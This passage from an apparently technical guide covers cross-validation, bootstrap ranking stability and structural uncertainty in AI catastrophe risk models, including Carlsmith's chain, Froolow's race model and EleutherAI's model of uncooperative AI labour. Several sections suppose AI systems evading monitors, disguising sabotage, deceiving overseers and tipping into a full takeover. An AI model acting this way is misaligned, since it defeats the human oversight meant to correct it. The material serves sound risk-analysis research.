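If R² is high but predictive R² is low or negative, the regression is overfitting the particular runs in the sample. The analyst should use fewer terms, add more runs or look for a few extreme results that dominate the fit. If both measures are low and close together, the poor fit comes from something the regression leaves out rather than from overfitting. It may be missing a curved effect, an interaction or random variation within each run.

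### Keeping related runs together

Cross-validation gives too favourable a score if the left-out runs are near copies of runs used for fitting. Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* with a simulation of foxes hunting grass-eating bandicoots. A run ends with both species extinct, only the bandicoots alive, or both alive. The team drew 650 combinations of 13 inputs and ran each with 20 seeds, giving 13,000 runs.

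The team divided those runs into ten folds and kept all 20 runs of each combination in the same fold. Random assignment would have put runs from almost every combination in both the training and test data, so a flexible statistical model could have scored well by memorising what usually happens at each combination. The team also gave each fold a similar mix of outcomes. This matters when one outcome is rare, because a fold with no examples of it cannot be used to test whether the model predicts it.

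Tested this way, a neural network predicted the outcome correctly in 80.1 percent of runs, compared with 58 percent for always guessing that both species survive. The team put the best achievable accuracy at 89.6 percent, because runs with identical inputs can end differently.

In AI risk models, runs that share an expert should often be kept together when the analyst divides runs between fitting a regression and testing it. Murray and colleagues take all the values in a run from one expert's distributions. If some of that expert's runs are used for fitting and others for testing, the test shows only that the regression can predict results for an expert whose runs helped to fit it. Holding out all of one expert's runs tests whether the relationship holds for someone else's judgments. Five experts allow only five such tests, even with thousands of runs, so the resulting score is rough. Runs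 that share a scenario should also be kept together if the analyst wants to apply the regression to a new scenario.

### Penalising large coefficients

An analyst who cannot get more runs can make the regression less responsive to noise by adding a penalty for large coefficients. With all variables standardised, *ridge* regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

average squared error + λΣb²,

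and the *lasso* minimises

average squared error + λΣ|b|.

A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. With a very large number of runs of the three-step chain, the unpenalized coefficients are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.30. Ridge regression with λ = 1 halves them to 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15. The lasso with λ = 0.7 subtracts 0.35 from each and stops at zero, which leaves 0.25, 0.08 and 0.

The lasso removed p3, although that input has a total index of 0.27. A zero coefficient means that including the input would improve the fit by less than it would increase the penalty, so it doesn't show that the input is safe to fix at a single value. Ridge regression keeps every input and preserves their order in this example. When inputs are correlated, ridge tends to spread the weight across them, while the lasso often keeps one and drops the others. Which one it keeps can change from sample to sample.

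Analysts usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best cross-validation score. That winning score is too optimistic, because luck helped to select it. *Nested* cross-validation separates the choice from the test:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Divide the remaining runs into inner folds, and use them to choose λ by ordinary cross-validation.
3. Refit the regression to all the remaining runs with the chosen λ.
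4. Score it on the outer fold, which had no part in the choice.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds.

With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 values of λ, this takes 505 fits, which is a trivial amount of computing for a linear regression.

Any other choice based on the results also belongs inside the cross-validation loop. Suppose an analyst with 50 runs of pure noise searches the 230 terms for those that correlate best with the result. The largest correlation will typically be about 0.4. If the analyst keeps the best few terms and then cross-validates, the left-out runs will already have influenced the selection, so the regression will seem to predict them. If the analyst instead repeated the selection inside the loop, the chosen terms would probably differ from fold to fold, which would show that the ranking was unreliable.

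### Accurate predictions with an unstable order

A regression can predict well without ranking the inputs reliably. Suppose the result is the sum of two inputs with the same distribution. A regression on both inputs predicts every run perfectly, but their standardised coefficients differ only because one input happened to vary more in the sample, so the two inputs are equally likely to rank first.

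More flexible statistical models are also prone to what Saves, Palar and colleagues call the Rashōmon effect, in which several models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs. In the aircraft study, an emulator fitted to 300 runs had an error of only 1.42 percent on the other 700, but the importance of one input, the layout of the motors and generators, still depended on how the team measured it. The layout scored notably higher on Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every possible combination of the others, than on a measure of how the average prediction changes with the layout. The team trusts the Shapley values more because the other measure needs a rule of thumb for inputs whose possible values have no natural order.

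The regression for the three-step chain ranked the inputs correctly even though its R² was only 0.64, so an analyst has to test the ranking separately from the predictions.

### Resampling and new seeds

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a ranking would vary without any new runs:

1. Draw N runs at random from the original N, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs then appear more than once, and about 37 percent do not appear at all.
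2. Recalculate the scores and rank the inputs.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. For each input, report the range that covers the middle 95 percent of its ranks. For each pair, report how often one input outranks the other.

If runs share an expert, the analyst should resample by expert, keeping all of each expert's runs together. For the pick-freeze method, the analyst has to keep each row of sample A with its matching rows in sample B and the copies.

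The share of bootstrap resamples in which one input leads can overstate how certain that lead is. If two inputs have equal influence, but one leads by one standard error in the original sample by chance, it will also lead in about 84 percent of the resamples. The bootstrap treats the original sample as the whole population, so the chance lead carries over into the resamples.

Saves, Palar and colleagues resampled their 300 fitting runs 100 times and fitted a new emulator to each resample. They removed duplicate runs, which left about 190 in each resample. For a simple average, removing duplicates makes the interval about a quarter too narrow, because the resamples resemble each other more than independent samples would. The effect on their importance scores is harder to predict, but the published intervals may be too narrow.

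When runs take little compute, it is better to repeat the whole simulation with new seeds. Repeating it with the old seed reproduces the same draws and accidental correlations, so it checks the code but not the stability of the ranking. Newman and colleagues tested stability by increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 3,000 and then to 10,000. For a river simulator with six inputs, the ranking was much the same at 3,000 runs as at 10,000. For two simulators with 12 and 13 inputs, some of the rankings still changed between 3,000 and 10,000. Comparing two independent sets of 10,000 runs would show how much of the final ranking is reproducible.

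The Spearman coefficient can compare the rankings from two repetitions, but it doesn't show where they differ. With seven inputs, swapping the first and second gives a coefficient of 0.96, and so does swapping the sixth and seventh, although only the first swap would change what an analyst studies next.

Saves, Palar and colleagues propose a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It divides the importance of the input in place j by log₂(j + 1), then adds the results. The usual form divides this sum by the original ranking's sum, so an identical ranking scores 1. Suppose three inputs have importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Swapping the last two gives a score of 0.97, and swapping the first two gives 0.87. But a complete reversal still scores 0.70, so rankings that disagree seriously can get a score that looks fairly close to 1.

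### Agreement between ranking methods

Another check is to rank the inputs by several methods. Newman and colleagues applied seven methods to each of their three simulators. They included linear regression, Sobol indices and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. To measure agreement, they used Kendall's W, which is

12S/(m²(n³ − n))

for m methods and n inputs. To find S, the analyst adds up the ranks each input receives, and then sums the squared differences between these totals and their mean. W is 1 if all the methods give the same order, and 0 if every input has the same total.

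| Output | Inputs | Kendall's W | R² of the linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 6 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Dissolved phosphorus in a river | 13 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Barley harvest | 12 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

These values of W correspond to average Spearman coefficients of roughly 0.77, 0.87 and 0.80 between pairs of methods. The linear regressions often ranked the inputs much as the other methods did, even though their R² was well below the 0.7 rule of thumb. Applying the rule would therefore have meant discarding some useful rankings.

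Methods can have a high W and still give scores that differ enough to matter for a decision. For river flow, the two leading inputs had total indices of 0.50 and 0.49 (scaled to sum to 1 across all inputs), but a single decision tree gave them 0.27 and 0.69. For phosphorus, the linear regression gave 0.25 to both the phosphorus concentration of the groundwater and the time constant for groundwater flow, while their scaled total indices were 0.14 and 0.54. An analyst deciding how to spend research money on these two inputs would split it evenly based on the regression, but would spend it on the time constant based on the total indices.

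Some methods also give positive importance scores to inputs that have no effect on the output. The random forests never scored any input below 0.01, even where the total index rounded to zero. An analyst can easily estimate this minimum score by adding a column of random numbers to the data as a dummy input. There is no reason to rank real inputs that score no higher than the dummy.

For river flow and the barley harvest, Kendall's W had a p-value below 0.001. This is strong evidence that the methods' rankings are related, but some agreement was expected because the methods all analyse the same simulator. They could also agree and still be wrong if they share a mistake, such as an unrealistic range for one of the inputs.

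### A linear ranking that left out 87 percent

The fox and bandicoot simulation shows how badly methods can disagree. Saves, Mastio and colleagues first ran 650 combinations of inputs over wide ranges, with five seeds each. They scored a run 0 if both species went extinct, 0.5 if only the bandicoots survived and 1 if both survived. A linear analysis had an R² of 43 percent and ranked the share of grassland open to hunting as the most influential input.

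Both species died out in 60 percent of those runs. The team therefore narrowed the ranges of three inputs to concentrate on cases where survival was in doubt, and drew the 13,000 runs described above. The share of variance explained by the linear analysis (R²) fell to 12.9 percent. The team also calculated Sobol indices from the neural network and listed the six most influential inputs by that measure.

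| Input | Share in the linear analysis | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy bandicoots get from food | 0.09% | 7.6% | 45.9% |
| Share of grassland open to hunting | 3.00% | 4.7% | 38.7% |
| Energy foxes get from food | 2.86% | 2.2% | 28.6% |
| Share of land under grass | 0.04% | 5.2% | 27.4% |
| Hunting quota for foxes | 4.11% | 2.1% | 21.8% |
| Growth rate of plants | 0.85% | 5.8% | 17.8% |

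The Spearman coefficient between the linear shares and the total indices is −0.14 for these six inputs. The linear analysis suggests that the fox quota matters most and the bandicoots' food hardly matters, but the food ranks first by total index and the quota ranks fifth.

Overfitting does not explain the difference. Even if each of the 650 combinations counted as only one run, 13 irrelevant inputs would have an expected R² of 0.02. The predictive R² would be nearly as high as the R², and the bandicoots' food would probably still rank far below the fox quota after resampling. An analyst could therefore find the linear ranking fairly stable without learning that it missed most of what determines survival.

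However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages the linear analysis, which used the scores of individual runs. Those scores include chance, whereas the Sobol indices describe the network's estimated probability that both species survive. For the same output and independent inputs, an input's linear share cannot exceed its first-order index, apart from estimation error. Here the linear share is higher for both fox inputs, so part of the disagreement may come from the different outputs or from errors in the network. Regressing the network's estimated probability on the inputs would show how much comes from the straight-line assumption.

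### Which inputs the containment study can order

The containment study by Ozer and colleagues ranked seven inputs by their correlation with a simulated security incident. The study gives 95 percent intervals for the incident rates but not for the correlations. Intervals for the correlations are easy to add, because the standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√N, where N is the number of runs. With 100,000 runs the standard error is 0.0032, so a 95 percent interval extends about 0.0062 on either side of the estimate. The standard error of the difference between two correlations is about √2 times that of a single correlation, or 0.0045.

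| Input | Correlation | 95% interval | Lead over the next input, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.0884 | 0.082 to 0.095 | 12.1 |
| Monitoring weakness | 0.0343 | 0.028 to 0.041 | 2.8 |
| Credential weakness | 0.0216 | 0.015 to 0.028 | 0.07 |
| Reward pressure | 0.0213 | 0.015 to 0.028 | 1.1 |
| Task difficulty | 0.0165 | 0.010 to 0.023 | 0.8 |
| Isolation weakness | 0.0130 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 1.8 |
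| Authorisation weakness | 0.0049 | −0.001 to 0.011 | |

Capability clearly ranks first. Monitoring weakness is probably second, although its lead of 2.8 standard errors is weaker evidence with 21 pairs of inputs to compare than it would be with one. The simulation cannot determine whether credential weakness or reward pressure ranks higher. If the true gap between them were exactly the published 0.0003, rerunning the simulation with a new seed would reverse their order about 47 percent of the time.

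The 100,000 runs are too few to separate the two inputs because only 2,498 of them ended in an incident, and the correlation depends on how the inputs in those runs differ from the rest. Credential weakness was higher in the incident runs by about 0.138 standard deviations and reward pressure by about 0.136, each with a standard error of about 0.02.

Distinguishing a true gap of 0.0003 between the two correlations from zero would take about 85 million runs, or far fewer if the output were each run's probability of an incident. Those runs would be of little use, since a rough calculation from the published equations puts the two true correlations within a few percent of each other. It would be more accurate to report that credential weakness, reward pressure, task difficulty and isolation weakness have similar influence in this configuration and that their order is uncertain.

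For authorisation weakness, the interval includes zero. Its true correlation is positive because the equations give it an effect on detection, but these runs do not establish that. Ozer and colleagues suggest that inputs with more influence deserve better incident data. The ranking supports that advice for capability and probably for monitoring, but it gives no reason to collect data on credentials before data on reward pressure.

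### Predicting the risk model is not predicting the world

All of these tests compare a regression or a ranking with runs of the risk model, so they cannot detect a route to catastrophe that the risk model omits. Researchers could therefore prioritize the wrong input even if the regression has a predictive R² of 0.99 and its ranking never changes with the seed.

Testing the risk model itself requires outside evidence. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage from AI-assisted attacks. If consistent yearly estimates of real damage showed no increase, that would be strong evidence against the risk model and a reason to review its variables as well as its estimates. For harms that have never happened, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model separately, for example with randomised trials of particular scenarios. A trial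 could measure how much an AI system helps people with one step of an attack, which could show that an input is wrong even if the regression fits every run.

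## When the structure of the risk model is disputed

An influence ranking that is stable under one risk model can change under another with a different structure. Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability of 0.7 given the steps before it. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Someone who accepts every 0.7 but believes there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with that 12 percent probability, would put the chance that at least one leads there at 1 − (1 − 0.118)³, or about 31 percent.

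### The same inputs in two structures

The ranking of the inputs can also change. The three probabilities from the small example, with the same beta distributions, could instead be the chances that each of three independent safeguards fails. If one working safeguard is enough to prevent catastrophe, all three must fail for it to occur, and its probability is still p1 × p2 × p3. If preventing catastrophe requires all three safeguards to work, a single failure is enough to cause it.

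| | Catastrophe if all three fail | Catastrophe if any one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | p1 × p2 × p3 | 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3) |
| Mean probability | 4% | 76% |
| First-order index of p1 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| First-order index of p2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| First-order index of p3 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The ranking reverses even though the information about the safeguards is unchanged. In the chain, p1 ranks first because its standard deviation is large relative to its mean. In the other structure, the result depends on the chance that each safeguard holds. For the first safeguard, that chance averages 80 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, a quarter of the average. For the third, it averages 50 percent with a standard deviation of 25 points, half of the average.

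Ozer and colleagues' perturbation test could not reveal a reversal of this kind, because every perturbed version of their model kept the same equations.

### Chains toward catastrophe and chains toward survival

In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe happens only if all six premises hold. Critics object that splitting an outcome into many steps biases the estimate of its probability downward, which some of them call the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people are wary of giving any step a high probability. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 50 percent likely ought to give six equally likely steps 89 percent each. If that feels overconfident and they answer 80 percent instead, the product drops to 26 percent.

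People may also forget to condition on the earlier steps. Step 5 of Carlsmith's chain assumes a world in which AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion in damage, which means many precautions must have failed. An assessor who pictures today's world will probably give that step too low a probability. A longer chain is also more likely to leave out a route to catastrophe that bypasses one of its steps.

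The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who posts online as So8res, thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* accept that the risk is at least 5 percent but call that figure much too low. So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He believes that most possible outcomes are ruinous and only a narrow path avoids them. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains that, in his view, many groups are working on artificial general intelligence and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Preventing that would require someone to build an aligned system and then quickly use it to end the danger.

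The same article gives the opposing case, which it attributes partly to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Humanity has never had a complete plan for surviving its earlier dangers, so a risk model that requires one excludes the possibility of surviving without it. Forecasts of disaster also tend to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent it once they see it coming. The Cold War rivals avoided nuclear war despite their hostility.

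Caution in estimating each step lowers the probability of whichever outcome is at the end of the chain, including survival. If survival needs six things to go right and a hesitant assessor gives each of them 80 percent, the probability of survival is 26 percent and that of catastrophe is 74 percent. Multiplying is correct for any number of steps if each estimate is conditional on the earlier ones, so the length of a chain does not show that its result is too low. The dispute is about how hard alignment is, how fast AI systems will improve, and whether a single reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

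Widening the input distributions can also lower or raise the median risk, depending on whether the model's chain of steps ends in catastrophe or survival. In the Analytica version of Carlsmith's model, which ends in catastrophe, widening the distributions around his estimates lowers the median risk from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean hardly changes. In a chain that ends in survival, widening the distributions lowers the median chance of survival instead, so catastrophe looks more likely.

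### What the Analytica reconstruction lets users vary

Analytica is modelling software that shows a calculation as a diagram of linked quantities. The 2023 reconstruction of Carlsmith's argument has about 150 of these quantities, and readers can run it in a web browser.

Users can set the six probabilities with sliders or use the estimates of Carlsmith, any of his reviewers or the median reviewer. They can also put a distribution around each estimate, with a spread taken from the disagreement between reviewers or set at one of several levels from zero upward. The time limit does not appear in the calculation, so users can change it, for example from 2070 to 2100, by entering their probabilities for the new date.

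Another set of controls covers what the project calls outside views, which judge the risk by comparison with other cases instead of following a causal chain. These cases include the arrival of a new and more intelligent species, and the track record of predictions about human extinction, the distant future and transformative technologies. The user rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the comparisons suggest catastrophe, and sets the weight of the chain relative to the outside views. A weight of 3 makes the chain count three times as much.

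Users can't change the chain itself. Someone who agrees with Soares can raise all six sliders, but can't add a second route to catastrophe or make survival depend on several conditions. The outside views help in part, because a user who distrusts the chain can give it less weight. But they don't describe how a catastrophe would happen, so they can't show which step or safeguard would matter if the chain were wrong.

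The project also proposed a shorter version, which merges the first two steps into a forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive and the last three into the chance of a takeover by a misaligned system. With Carlsmith's own numbers, the merged takeover step comes to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25 percent, and the final answer is still 5 percent. Merging steps changes the result only if people's answer to the broader question differs from the product of their answers to the separate steps, and that difference measures how much the splitting affected their answers.

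At a later workshop on the model, participants found the $1 trillion threshold in step 4 a poor fit for some takeover scenarios, such as a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. They thought Carlsmith's structure leans toward optimism but did not want to replace it with a pessimistic one. They suggested giving the outside views as much weight as the chain of steps.

### Froolow's race between catastrophe and alignment

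Froolow, whose survey supplied the inputs for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, later tested one of the structural assumptions of Carlsmith's chain in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. The chain gives the probability that every step to catastrophe occurs. It doesn't include when the steps occur, so it cannot represent something else happening first, such as researchers solving alignment in 2050 and preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened in 2055.

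Froolow therefore turned the chain into a model of which of three events happens first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI systems, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic or permanent totalitarian rule. Carlsmith's steps still lead to the AI catastrophe, but time now passes between them. Each run draws the dates from answers to the 2022 survey and records which event comes first. Froolow fixed the step probabilities at their survey means so that nobody could attribute the result to the earlier essay's sampling method.

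The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. In the survey, the median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. A calculation using only the medians would always put catastrophe first, but about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to come first. Within the new structure, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because it leaves more time for alignment research.

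Leaving an input out of a model is equivalent to assuming that it has no influence. Carlsmith's chain has no input for the date of alignment, so no sensitivity analysis of the chain could have ranked that date.

However, the direction of the change was certain in advance, because adding outcomes that could happen before an AI catastrophe can only reduce the estimated chance of that catastrophe. If Froolow had instead added several AI developers, each able to cause a catastrophe independently, the estimate would have risen. The essay therefore shows that a structural choice can move the estimate by a third, but not that the original chain's estimate is too high overall. Part of the reduction comes from other catastrophes happening first, and that part does not represent a gain in safety.

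Froolow doesn't claim that the race model is simply better than Carlsmith's. The race model assumes that alignment is solved in a single step and that the solution removes the risk entirely, while Carlsmith's more abstract chain avoids both assumptions. The race model is also more complicated and needs dates that few people can estimate well.

### EleutherAI's two pools of AI labour

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a risk model with no chain of steps. The model divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI systems into two pools: cooperative labour, which helps people oversee and correct future systems, and uncooperative labour, which makes this harder. Each pool tends to produce more of its own kind.

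Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, through oversights or poor understanding, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Nothing leaks the other way. Developers and cooperative AI systems find and fix some of the misbehaviour, while uncooperative systems work on evading detection. Once AI has outgrown human labour, the new uncooperative labour is proportional to

(1 − O) × [L × (1 − q) + K × q],

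where q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, L is leakage, K is self-propagation and O is the fraction of misbehaviour covered by fixes. K is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and a value of 1 means equally well. The share q rises when uncooperative labour makes up more of the new production than of the existing pool.

The equations measure time by the growth of AI labour, not by the calendar. A fast and a slow period of AI development therefore follow the same path and differ only in how long they take.

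In the central case, q starts at 5 percent, L is 0.062 and K is 1. Monitoring initially detects half of all misbehaviour, and developers have fixed 56 percent of what it detects, so O is 0.28. If O stayed at that level, q would settle at about 16 percent. But more uncooperative labour means more work on evasion, which lowers O to about 0.19. As a result, q settles at about 25 percent.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10 percent as high-risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. It lists several changes that would each bring the central case below 10 percent: cutting leakage by about half, lowering K below 0.7, tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast. Changing only the starting share or the properties of human labour would not be enough, because the path converges to the same result as AI labour comes to dominate.

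The group also sampled seven inputs from wide ranges, with some constraints tying them to present observations. About 35 percent of the sampled worlds stayed below the 10 percent line in the long run. That share depends on the ranges chosen, and the range for self-propagation, 0.85 to 1.35, extends further above the central value than below it.

The 35 percent also depends on the assumption that leakage and self-propagation are constant, but uncooperative systems might discover a new way to spread and exploit it until someone blocks it. When EleutherAI let both quantities fluctuate, the share of worlds below the line fell to 25–29 percent with moderate fluctuations and 20–27 percent with large ones. The lower figure in each range allows for occasional extreme fluctuations. Fluctuations reduce the share because a bad period can lead to a permanent loss of control, while a good one adds little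 lasting safety.

### A tipping point that a variance share conceals

The central case is close to a tipping point. Solving the published equations for the long-run share of uncooperative labour, with every other input at its central value, shows that a 3 to 4 percent rise in self-propagation is enough to turn a stable minority into a complete takeover.

| Self-propagation (K) | Long-run uncooperative share |
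|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.85 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 25% |
| 1.02 | 30% |
| 1.03 | 35% |
| 1.04 | 100% |

At values up to 1.03, developers eventually fix problems fast enough to offset the growth of uncooperative labour. At 1.04, the extra evasion weakens detection faster than developers can compensate, and the uncooperative share keeps rising until it reaches 100 percent.

A first-order index averages over the whole range of an input, so it can't show that the input's effect is concentrated at a tipping point. Suppose K is uniformly distributed between 0.85 and 1.35 and the other inputs stay fixed. About 99 percent of the variance in the long-run share then comes from whether K is above or below the tipping point. Raising K from 1.03 to 1.04, which is 2 percent of the range, adds 65 percentage points to the share. Raising it further to 1.35 covers more than 60 percent of the range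 but doesn't change the share.

The variance would be almost the same if a jump of that size happened at 1.16, because a result with two values has the same variance whether 62 or 38 percent of the draws are high. A decision-maker would see the two cases very differently, because the central estimate of 1 is comfortably below 1.16 but very close to the actual threshold, which is just below 1.04.

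The index also depends on which threshold the analyst chooses. With the other inputs at their central values, no value of K in the sampled range brings the long-run share below 10 percent. If the output is whether the share stays below 10 percent, K has an index of 0, even though it determines whether there is a takeover. A plot of the result against K would show all of this, and so would a statement of how far each input can move from its central value before the outcome changes.

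The exact position of the tipping point deserves less trust than its existence. EleutherAI designed the equations for a world in which uncooperative labour is a small minority, but its share is already 35 percent or more when the jump begins. At that level, uncooperative systems might openly fight the cooperative ones, and people might divert resources from building AI to controlling it, but the equations include neither response.

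EleutherAI's interpretation of misbehaviour data has an even larger effect than the tipping point. The group uses present rates of misbehaviour, such as deception in ordinary use and sabotage in simulated tasks, to estimate the rate of misbehaviour that spreads to later systems. Most misbehaviour today does not spread, but the group expects more of it to spread in future. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the long-run uncooperative share is about 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent. If leakage falls by the same factor, the equations do not tip into takeover until K is about 1.26. The warning about a 4 percent rise therefore depends on what the misbehaviour data represent, and testing wider ranges for K would not reveal this dependence.

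### Working with several structures

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts describes an emerging consensus that the field should expect to need several risk models. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is accurate near the threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately represents how each safeguard works. The other reason is that nobody knows which structure is right, so comparing several is more defensible than relying on one.

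The simplest approach is to run the rival structures side by side and report every result. If the results agree, confidence in the estimate increases, and if they disagree, the analyst can look for the assumption responsible, as Froolow did with timing. The comparison requires outputs that mean the same thing, and often they don't. For example, EleutherAI's 25 percent is a share of AI labour and Carlsmith's 5 percent is a probability of existential catastrophe, so the two figures cannot be meaningfully compared.

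An analyst can also sample the structure as another input. In the example with three safeguards, the analyst would first draw, for each run, whether one failure is enough for catastrophe or all three safeguards have to fail. If both structures are equally likely, that choice accounts for 87 percent of the variance. The first-order indices are about 0.03 each for p2 and p3 and about 0.02 for p1. If the "any failure" structure has a probability of only 5 percent, the choice still accounts for about 80 percent of the variance.

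This shows that research on the safeguards' failure rates should wait until someone has established how the safeguards work together. But it assumes that the analyst can list the plausible structures and give each a probability. The result also depends on how the analyst draws up the list. If the list contains three slightly different versions of Carlsmith's chain and one model of Soares's view, equal probabilities give the chain three quarters of the weight.

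Weighted averaging requires the same list and probabilities, but reduces the results to one number. With equal weights, the safeguard example gives 40 percent, although one structure has a mean of 4 percent and the other 76 percent. The average suits a decision with fixed stakes, as does an average over the runs of a single model, but a reader could mistake it for a risk that one of the models predicts.

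*Bayesian model averaging* sets the weights partly by how well each model has predicted past data:

weight of a model ∝ prior probability × probability the model gave to what happened.

Jackson and colleagues point to the use of model averaging in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting, where it has produced well-calibrated probabilities. Weather forecasters can score their models against outcomes every day, but a period without an AI catastrophe would provide little evidence for choosing between the six-step chain and the three-route model. If the two start with equal weights, surviving the whole period would raise the chain's weight only from 50 to 56 percent.

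Predictions about intermediate events could help in weighting the competing models. EleutherAI's model implies that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI system, and the group found this pattern in the reports that Anthropic publishes with its AI models. But almost any model in which audits improve would predict the same thing, so the finding should barely change the weights. EleutherAI's model also implies that observed misbehaviour will start to curve upward as AI takes over more of its own development, unless people put more effort into preventing misbehaviour. That would be a better test, because a model in which misbehaviour rarely spreads gives no reason to expect such a curve.

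Analysts who report only the conclusions that hold in every structure do not need to weight the structures. In the safeguard example, the two structures rank the inputs in opposite orders, but if the three improvements cost the same, halving p3 is at least as good as halving p1 or p2 in both. If catastrophe requires all three failures, halving any one of the probabilities halves the mean risk, from 4 to 2 percent. If any failure is enough, the mean risk falls from 76 percent to 73 percent when p1 is halved, 68 percent when p2 is halved and 64 percent when p3 is halved.

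Jackson and colleagues find it encouraging when two models rank interventions in the same order despite very different estimates of annual damage, because decision-makers may need only the ranking. They add that the strength of evidence required also depends on the purpose. Rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough to prioritise safeguards, while enforcing a limit on risk may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. They leave open how to combine models systematically and how to explain conflicting results to policymakers.

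Which conclusions hold under every model structure depends on which structures are compared. Including an implausible structure can cause a sound conclusion to be rejected, and comparing only similar structures can make a doubtful conclusion look secure. The Analytica reconstruction and Froolow's race model both take their steps to catastrophe from Carlsmith, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that those steps are right.

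## When inputs depend on each other

Most of the sampling methods described so far draw each input independently, which is often unrealistic. Inputs are dependent if learning the value of one changes what an analyst should believe about another. For example, if AI systems are better at deceiving their overseers than expected, every safeguard that relies on catching them will fail more often than expected. Dependence can change the mean risk, the width of its distribution and the ranking of the inputs, yet Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook it.

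### What a conditional probability already covers

A chain of conditional probabilities allows for dependence between events. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 percent of an AI system's attempts at sabotage. If their misses were unrelated, 1 percent of attempts would get past both. But if both tend to miss attempts disguised in the same ways, the second might miss 60 percent of those that got past the first, and 6 percent would get past both. Entering 60 percent for the second step fully accounts for this dependence. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who learns from 100 failed phishing attempts before making the 101st, so its chance of success has to depend on the earlier attempts.

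The modeller may still doubt both numbers. If AI systems learn to disguise sabotage better than expected, the 10 percent and the 60 percent are both too low. The two inputs therefore depend on each other, even though the second step is already conditional on the first.

### A common cause, an optimistic expert and a calibration

The monitors' miss rates depend on each other because they are all affected by how skilled AI systems are at disguise. A common cause can also raise the risk through one input and lower it through another. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, more capable AI enables more sophisticated cyberattacks but also improves the tools that defend against them.

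Dependence can also come from the people who supply the numbers. An expert who is optimistic in general may give a low probability for every step, even if the steps are unrelated. In Froolow's survey, keeping each respondent's answers together raised the mean risk from 9.65 to 17.3 percent. Some of that increase may reflect respondents' beliefs about a common cause, such as how capable AI will become, and some may reflect temperament. The answers alone aren't enough to separate the two. The distinction matters because research could settle a disagreement about AI capability, while addressing a difference in temperament requires more experts or a test of how accurate their past forecasts were.

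The remaining source is calibration, which means choosing input values so that the risk model reproduces known data. EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour needs to know what share of AI labour is uncooperative today, but developers can only count the misbehaviour they notice. The group estimates from two companies' monitoring and audits that observed misbehaviour is about 2.5 percent, so

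true share × fraction observed = 2.5 percent.

The same data fit a true share of 5 percent if developers observe half of all misbehaviour, or nearly 40 percent if they observe only about 7 percent of it. The group's formula links the true share to a third input, leakage (the accidental production of uncooperative labour), because a larger share needs more leakage to sustain it. The leakage figures in this table come from applying that formula with a level trend and EleutherAI's central values for everything else.

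| Fraction observed | True share | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 0.06 |
| 30% | 8.3% | 0.09 |

EleutherAI's simulation doesn't keep this link. It draws the fraction of misbehaviour observed from 30 to 90 percent but starts every sampled world with a true share of 5 percent. This implies observed misbehaviour of 1.5 to 4.5 percent, which is within the group's range for the data of 1 to 5 percent. But worlds with poor monitoring never start with a higher true share than the rest, and the simulation draws the leakage from AI labour independently of the fraction observed. Restoring the link would make poor monitoring and high leakage occur together more often. Without a rerun, it is hard to tell how much this would change the group's finding that 35 percent of worlds stay below its high-risk line.

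### How dependence changes the mean and the spread

For two inputs with correlation r, the mean of their product is the product of their means plus r times both standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 between the first two inputs of the three-step chain, the mean of p1 × p2 is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.200 × 0.283 = 0.108,

compared with 0.08 if they are independent. If p3 remains independent of both, the mean probability of catastrophe rises from 4 to 5.4 percent. A correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 2.6 percent. The mean changes because a product is large only when its factors are large at the same time, and a positive correlation makes this happen more often.

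Independent sampling also tends to make the output too narrow, because high draws for some inputs cancel low draws for others. If a risk model adds ten equally uncertain inputs and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the output's standard deviation is 2.3 times what independent sampling would give.

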